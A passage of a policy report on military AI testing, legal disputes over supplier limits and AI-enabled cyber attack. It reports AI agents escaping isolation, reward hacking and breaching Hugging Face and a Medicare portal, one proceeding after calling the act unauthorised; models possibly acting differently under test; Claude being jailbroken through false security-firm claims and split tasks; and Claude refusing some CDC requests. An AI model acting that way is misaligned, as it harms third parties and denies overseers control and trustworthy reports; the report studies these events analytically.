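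The last step is retesting. After a software change, testers rerun earlier tests to check that it has not damaged safety features. The directive also calls for more testing when a system moves to a new environment. With machine learning, it can be hard to tell which changes matter. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Skipping the review is sensible when the only change is a new mounting bracket, but retraining a model on a few thousand new images may change its behaviour in ways that nobody can see until they test it again.

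The Pentagon might not have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship even if it had followed every step, because Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, not an analyst's chatbot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the US should treat targeting software, including software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of the chain under the directive, but probably not a general chatbot that an analyst consults.

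### The 2026 update and other countries' rules

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The update must allow for rapidly changing AI capabilities and ensure that the systems the Pentagon adopts respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify how the directive's definitions, required tests or senior review should change.

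The update does not appear to have been published. On 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it. Similarly, in April it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that this doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Until a new directive is published, nobody outside government can say whether it strengthens or weakens the tests.

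NSPM-11 also directs agencies to prioritise research into reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, and calls for an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. Companies must not be able to alter a system that troops depend on unless the government knows about the change and approves it. Without this rule, a supplier's unannounced update could leave troops with a model that nobody has tested.

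Other countries may gain little from this work. Under the memorandum, officials submit the test methods at "appropriate classification levels" and publish them only "where appropriate".

British policy covers more kinds of system than Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, applies to AI across defence, so it covers a chatbot for intelligence analysts as well as weapons. It calls for assessment and assurance throughout a system's life, and for a named senior officer in each defence organisation to be responsible for AI. It is hard to judge from outside how closely British projects follow the policy.

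China does not appear to have published test rules as detailed as the American ones, but in a 2021 paper submitted to a UN arms conference, it urged states to keep weapons under human control. An expert quoted in Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) said that the Chinese are "very concerned about keeping that technology under control". The article's claim that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military at all seems too strong. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by researchers at Georgetown University, identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in one year of Chinese military purchasing records. These purchases do not prove that troops rely on the equipment, but an armed force that buys on this scale has the same reasons as the American one to want AI that works.

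### How many tests are enough

Suppose a navy wants evidence that its ship-recognition software makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 uses. If it runs trials and sees no mistakes, it needs to know how many trials without a mistake are enough to trust the result.

If the software fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is:

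(1 − p)ⁿ

The navy wants to be 95% confident, which means that software with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 should have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. So it needs the smallest n for which:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The navy therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if the test plan allows one failure. If each trial requires a real ship at sea and the navy can run two a day, 2,995 trials take about four years. For a failure rate of 1 in a million, the navy would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

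Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high when many people use a system. In January 2026 the Pentagon said it wanted to give AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel. If each of them asked one question a day and one answer in 1,000 was seriously wrong, they would get 3,000 seriously wrong answers a day. Most would do no harm, but some could, such as a wrong answer about the cargo of a Chinese ship.

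The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and either assumption can be wrong. Suppose the navy has only 30 basic scenarios and makes about 100 variations of each by changing details such as the time of day. Software that handles one variation will probably handle the others, so each variation adds less information than a new scenario would. If the correlation between variations of the same scenario is a moderate 0.2, a standard correction for grouped data makes the 2,995 trials equivalent to only about 144 independent ones. Completing them all without a failure would then support a failure rate below about 2%.

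Test results can also mislead when the software is used in different conditions. Suppose the software never fails in clear weather but fails 2% of the time in fog, and only 30 of the 2,995 trials take place in fog. The software has about a 55% chance of passing every trial. If the navy then sends it to a region where half of all sightings happen in fog, it will fail about 1% of the time, ten times the rate that the test seemed to rule out. An enemy can make this worse by looking for conditions in which the software is more likely to fail and attacking only then.

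General-purpose models make it hard even to decide what to sample. The navy can list the distances, angles and weather in which its software will encounter ships, but nobody can list everything an analyst might ask a chatbot. Thousands of correct answers about shipping manifests reveal little about how it would handle a question on missile ranges. When a supplier releases a new version, some of the evidence from earlier tests may no longer apply. NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing but also tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly and from several suppliers.

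A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues, in the survey of AI safety discussed earlier, reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, the trials measure how it behaves when tested, and running 30,000 instead of 3,000 would only make that measurement more precise.

Testing can still help. The navy can approve the software for clear weather only, or add a separate mechanism that blocks attacks outside a set area and test that mechanism on its own. It can also gather evidence from early use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter in which the officials in charge of the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare project promised that systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and that exercises, competitions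 and combat would decide which ones expand. Combat is the most realistic test available, but it provides few comparable trials, and failures may harm the navy's own sailors. For the most demanding uses, the evidence may not exist yet. In a dispute with the Pentagon, covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly called frontier AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

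### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when making decisions in a crisis. These experiments can show whether a model's behaviour is consistent enough for a government to plan around, but they can't measure a failure rate, because experts disagree about the right decision.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight AI agents run fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the agents chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers repeated the game with five language models and three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyber attack). All five models escalated in some runs, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.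 A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most extreme. All five models are now several generations old.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a preprint. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered or made major concessions, although some reduced the level of violence.

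For a military tester, the most useful finding may be that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games could have concluded that it was cautious. This is the same problem as with fog, except that nobody knew beforehand that a deadline was a condition worth testing.

The 95% figure is not the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack. The games involved no real casualties, the models may have treated them as fiction, and the rules determined which options were available and what effects they had. Payne's 21 games also used only three models, so they are not 21 independent samples of how AI behaves.

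Comparing language models with people in the same war game helps show which behavior comes from the models and which from the game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave more than 100 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same scenario. The models and the experts broadly agreed overall but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players, but telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that used such models to rehearse a crisis could therefore get results that depend more on its choice of software than on the people being simulated.

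## When military demand works against safety

Armed forces need AI that they can predict, but they also want it quickly, on their own terms and for as many missions as it can handle. Each of these other aims can reduce the safety that military demand would otherwise produce.

### Speed

In a memo to senior leaders on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wanted suppliers' latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) noted that Microsoft had taken 18 months to bring GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud.

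Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers", meaning policies that slow experiments and the delivery of new systems. His list includes policies on testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is a department policy, so the board could apparently waive parts of it.

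Hegseth's justification was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay can get troops killed if an enemy fields better systems first. It can also leave them using an older model that makes more mistakes than its successor. Hegseth wrote that new models were becoming more robust every day. He wanted feedback from operators within days, since they may find faults that a laboratory would miss. Quick approval also gets fixes to the troops sooner.

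Critics of rapid adoption reply that rushing out a faulty system can do more harm than upgrading late, which was part of Senator Gallego's concern about autonomous weapons. The 30-day target also leaves little time to gather evidence. The navy in the earlier example could run two trials a day at sea, or 60 in 30 days. If the software passed them all, the navy could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 5%, when the goal was 0.1%. Engineers can run thousands of tests on a computer in that time, but those tests may miss failures that would occur at sea.

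Hegseth's argument is strongest where the alternative is no protection, as at a base with no other defence against incoming drones, and much weaker for software that could start a fight by mistake. The memo does not distinguish between these cases. Under it, officials must rank projects by speed and impact, and measure how quickly they deploy systems and how much people use them, but the memo sets no measure of how often the systems fail. This gives project managers a reason to cut testing short. NSPM-11, which followed in June, calls for both speed and rigorous testing.

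### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The January memo also required that, within 180 days, AI contracts allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not set their own limits on military work. The Pentagon had already been arguing with Anthropic about such limits for months.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed history of the disagreement. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers permitted offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

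In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that its model Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

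Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore largely about who should have the final say. Thayer (2026) made the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system, a commander cannot be sure the system will be available for the mission.

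On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

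Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal instructions were narrower. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' defence work. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the contract clause bars them from using the products "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers an accounting program with Claude built in, for example, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether.

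Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, which led to cases in two courts and opposite results.

In California, the government defended the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and set the designation aside.

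The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He considered its motives irrelevant because the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now penalise any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike.

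Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep its ban. But the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products, and vetted government security teams can now use its Mythos 5.2 model to find software vulnerabilities (unwire.hk, 2026, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*).

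Both sides can claim to be defending reliability. A model is unreliable if it refuses a lawful order during an operation. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model is also unreliable if it attempts tasks beyond its abilities, and its maker may know better than its user which tasks those are. If suppliers can't set any limits, the department decides which tasks a model can handle, and it has told its staff to clear away testing rules that slow them down.

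The appeals court's reasoning could also affect other companies, because training a model to refuse certain tasks is a common safeguard. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which 17 former officials argued that companies cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Neomi Rao, another judge in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. That is a good reason to test models carefully, but it applies equally to other suppliers' models.

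It is too early to say whether the ruling has discouraged safeguards. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Pentagon appears to have accepted from OpenAI roughly the same limits it rejected from Anthropic. But the exact wording matters, because a clause that only repeats existing law does not let the supplier restrict lawful uses.

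### Using reliable weapons more often

Making a weapon more reliable can lead to more accidents if the military responds by using it much more. Suppose an army's targeting software makes a serious mistake once in 100 uses, so the army distrusts it and uses it only 100 times a year. The army should expect one serious mistake a year. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 1,000 and the army then uses the software 2,000 times a year, it should expect two. The improvement reduces the number of mistakes only if use grows less than tenfold.

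The army may also start using the software in places where each mistake does more harm, such as crowded cities or disputed borders. Some missions there would have gone ahead anyway with less accurate weapons, and in those cases the better software still saves lives.

There is little direct evidence on how reliability changes the use of autonomous weapons. The closest comparison is with remotely piloted drones, which governments can send on missions too dangerous for a pilot. Using drones more freely has not always led to escalation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that national security professionals escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed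 aircraft. But these cases involve the loss of a drone. An autonomous weapon that kills people by mistake would give the other side much more reason to retaliate.

Secrecy limits how far the benefits of military testing spread. If the American navy discovers that a ship-recognition model fails in fog, an allied navy or a coastguard using the same model would benefit from knowing. But an enemy who knew could wait for fog before attacking, so the navy has a good reason to keep the result secret. Other users may then discover the fault only through an accident.

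### The shared interest in avoiding accidental war

Rivals also gain when a military's AI behaves predictably. If a faulty American system fired on a Chinese ship, China would have to decide within hours whether the shot was an accident or the start of an attack. Better testing makes such an incident less likely. If China could see some of the test results, it would have more reason to believe that any incident that did occur was an accident.

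More reliable weapons could make accidental war less likely, but they could also make deliberate war more likely, because a government that trusts its weapons may be more willing to start one.

Governments have acknowledged the shared interest in several non-binding commitments:

| Commitment | United States | China | Other supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 | Yes | No | Britain and France |
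| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | About 60 countries in total |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No | Close to 60 in total by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | About 60 in total |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | 35 of the 85 countries attending, including Britain, France and Germany |

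Russia joined none of them. The US-led declaration calls for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most telling case because the two rivals agreed on something that protects both of them. It was also an easy promise to make, since neither leader had much reason to hand that decision to a machine. They did not define human control or agree on how to verify it.

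The Biden–Xi statement also leaves out much of the danger because it covers only the nuclear decision itself. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. A president could have full control over the launch order and still act on a false warning from an AI system, much as American commanders nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

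Support for broader declarations has weakened since 2023. China backed the one in The Hague but not the one in Seoul, and neither China nor the United States backed the one in A Coruña in February 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. Whether a country signs does not show whether its weapons are safe. Still, the record suggests that rivals find it easier to rule out a use they do not want than to limit weapons they hope will give them an advantage.

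### Who gains from military reliability

A single improvement in military software can help the state that owns it, help other countries and harm a rival. If an air force makes its software better at identifying aircraft, its own pilots are less likely to die from friendly fire, which is a private benefit to the state. The air force is also less likely to shoot down an airliner or start a war by mistake, and other countries share that benefit. But the software also makes attacks more effective, so a rival has to pay for better defences or accept greater danger.

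For other kinds of work, it is clearer who benefits. Secret knowledge of a weapon's faults mainly benefits the state that holds it. Human control over nuclear launches benefits every country, as do published methods for testing whether operators can stop a system. Software that makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed harms the target, no matter how well engineers have tested it.

A defence ministry's spending on AI reliability is a poor measure of its contribution to global safety. The ministry has its own reasons to pay for reliability that reduces friendly-fire deaths and makes attacks more effective. It has much less reason to pay for measures that reassure rivals, such as publishing test results or accepting outside checks, because these mostly benefit other countries and may reveal its weaknesses.

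## Protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled cyber attack

Power grids, hospitals and government offices run on software, and nearly all software has flaws that an attacker can use. AI models can now do much of the work of finding and exploiting these flaws. A government that guards against such attacks mainly wants to protect its own citizens, but some of its measures also protect countries that contribute nothing to them.

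### From a software flaw to a blackout

An attack on infrastructure starts with a weakness, such as a programming error or a badly configured server. The attacker has to exploit it to enter the network, then reach and disrupt critical systems. This could cause a blackout if those systems control a regional grid, or force doctors to cancel operations if they hold a hospital's records.

A cyber attack can fail at several points. Some flaws are impossible to exploit in practice. A power company may keep its office computers separate from its turbines, so an attacker who breaks into an office computer does not gain control of the power supply. A hospital with good backups may be running again within a day. A model's skill at finding flaws is therefore only part of the danger, which governments can reduce without changing the model.

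Finding serious software flaws used to require scarce experts, which limited both attackers and defenders. Robert Joyce, a former senior cyber official at the US National Security Agency, thinks AI has removed that limit. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Joyce (2026) called any code that an organisation relies on "a liability with a clock on it".

### What AISI has measured

The UK's AISI tests individual hacking skills with short, self-contained tasks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

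To measure the trend, AISI estimates how long each task in a separate set would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, AISI could not say whether their results marked the start of a faster trend.

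These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure how capable the best models are. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes results comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve. But the trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

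AISI uses its cyber ranges to test longer attacks. In its first attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation described earlier, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also finished a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, so it is more like an attack on a power station than The Last Ones is.

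In both simulations the attacker starts inside a small network that nobody is watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. At a real bank, security staff might notice the intruder after a few steps and disconnect the machine. The simulations also cannot show how long a blackout would last or whether engineers could restore power by hand. Zero Energy, the harder range that two OpenAI models broke into in December, had stronger controls but no human defenders. The evidence that AI can attack weakly defended networks is fairly strong, but these tests don't show how well it would do against an alert security team.

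### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is backed by the Chinese state was using its Claude models for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

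Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, banned the accounts, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. These errors protected the victims, because a more reliable model would have made the attackers more effective.

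Anthropic is the main source for this account and did not name the victims in its report, so outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure. The attackers stole information and did not shut anything down, but an intruder who can read a power company's files may later be able to disrupt its operations.

### Breaches that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got past both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and began looking for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

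OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but went ahead with it. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

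An investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An OpenAI team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

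OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends mostly on OpenAI's account for what happened before and after that week.

A smaller breach had already taken place in Australia on 19 June, local time, when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicine for an internal evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. When another agency's site denied it non-public data, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

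The Australian government did not detect the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, almost three months after the breach, when it emailed a public mailbox for security tips. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws this timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

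The Chinese campaign was deliberate misuse, while the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were unauthorised actions by the AI system itself. A developer can respond to misuse by banning the user, and a government can prosecute or impose sanctions. When an agent acts without authority, there may be nobody to deter, so the developer has to contain the agent, monitor it and train it not to cheat. OpenAI says it has since quarantined the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, tightened its isolation of agents and spent more on monitoring them. OpenAI could still stop the agents in the July breach, so it was not a full loss of control, but they had acted against the company's intentions for weeks before it stopped them.

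Both breaches happened during internal work, so a law that applied only when a company released a model might not have covered them. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases of their models hacking real systems during pre-release testing.

### Testing and safeguards in the model

Testing a model before release can warn a government of what attackers may soon be able to do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for the government to spend up to a month vetting the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The United States would get the warning first, but other countries would also benefit if officials shared the results or the developer strengthened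 its safeguards.

A safeguard in a model protects anyone its users might attack, including people whose governments did not pay for it. If Claude refuses to help someone break into a hospital, the refusal protects a hospital in Kenya as much as one in Ohio. The Chinese campaign shows that determined users can sometimes get around such safeguards.

Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI found that one such model trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Restricting the most capable models therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare, and that time appears to be shrinking.

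### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to use such a delay with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's own tests had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Westword reported about 50 initial participants, and Anthropic later expanded access to 150 organisations in 15 countries.

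Who benefits depends on what a participant fixes. A bank that repairs its own servers protects itself and its customers, while a company that repairs a popular web browser protects users in every country, including countries with no participants in the project.

The American government has tried to restrict others' access to Anthropic's models. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access. In June the administration ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all its customers. The order also cut off the NSA, which had been using Mythos to test its own systems, according to a New York Times report relayed by tportal's *Anthropicov AI otkrio brojne sigurnosne propuste u Nacionalnoj sigurnosnoj agenciji*.

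More than 100 security experts asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them because Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. But if other models were nearly as good, American defenders had alternatives too. The stronger objection is that foreign defenders who find flaws can also help Americans, since banks in London and New York often use the same software.

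### Patching and hardening

A patch, which corrects a flaw in software, is among the safety measures closest to being a global public good. When the maker of a common operating system releases one, every user in the world can install it.

*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers because it will find most of the flaws in a program instead of a small sample. But it predicts trouble in 2026 and 2027 because organisations install patches slowly.

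Simple arithmetic suggests another reason for trouble in the meantime. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders find and patch a share *d*. If each side's finds are random and independent, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is:

N × a × (1 − d)

For a program with 1,000 flaws, if both sides find the same share, the result is:

| Share found by each side | Flaws attackers know about | Flaws they can still use |
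|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 99% | 990 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 | about 1 |

Attackers gain at first because they find many flaws that defenders have missed, and they lose only when defenders have found nearly every flaw. Early access can help defenders. If they have already fixed half the flaws while attackers still know only 1%, attackers are left with about 5 instead of 250. The calculation probably understates how well patching works, because both sides tend to find the same easy flaws. But it also assumes that everyone installs every patch immediately, which is far too optimistic.

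Small organisations are often the slowest to patch their software. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* predicts that county water utilities, regional hospitals and small-town electricity co-operatives will have unpatched systems for years, because nobody there has time to do the work. Delay makes an attack more likely, since attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw in the old version.

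Hardening means making a particular network more difficult to attack, for example by installing patches, replacing old machines, separating critical systems and watching for intruders. AI can help with this work. By July, CISA, the main US civilian cyber defence agency, was using Mythos to audit government code (iTnews, *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code*, 2026). *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems.

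Most of the benefit of hardening infrastructure goes to the country that does it. Securing Britain's grid protects Britain's power supply but does little for Brazil, and attackers may move on to countries with weaker defences. Other countries also benefit when they share a power grid or depend on the same cloud provider.

Patching and hardening are complements, because a patch protects a water company only if the company installs it. A country that pays for technicians at its water companies gets more out of the patches others produce. Countries without enough technicians may gain little even from free patches.

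### When the defender also wants to attack

The NSA protects sensitive American government systems and also breaks into those of other countries. It has reportedly used Mythos for both purposes.

In June a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But the officials behind the New York Times report said that the NSA had run the tests in a tightly controlled environment, and that Mythos had identified flaws but had not exploited them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit the flaws immediately. The NSA declined to comment.

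The Financial Times reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the NSA could use the model to break into networks in China or Iran, but it is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* contrasted this offensive use with Anthropic's offer of the model to other institutions for defence.

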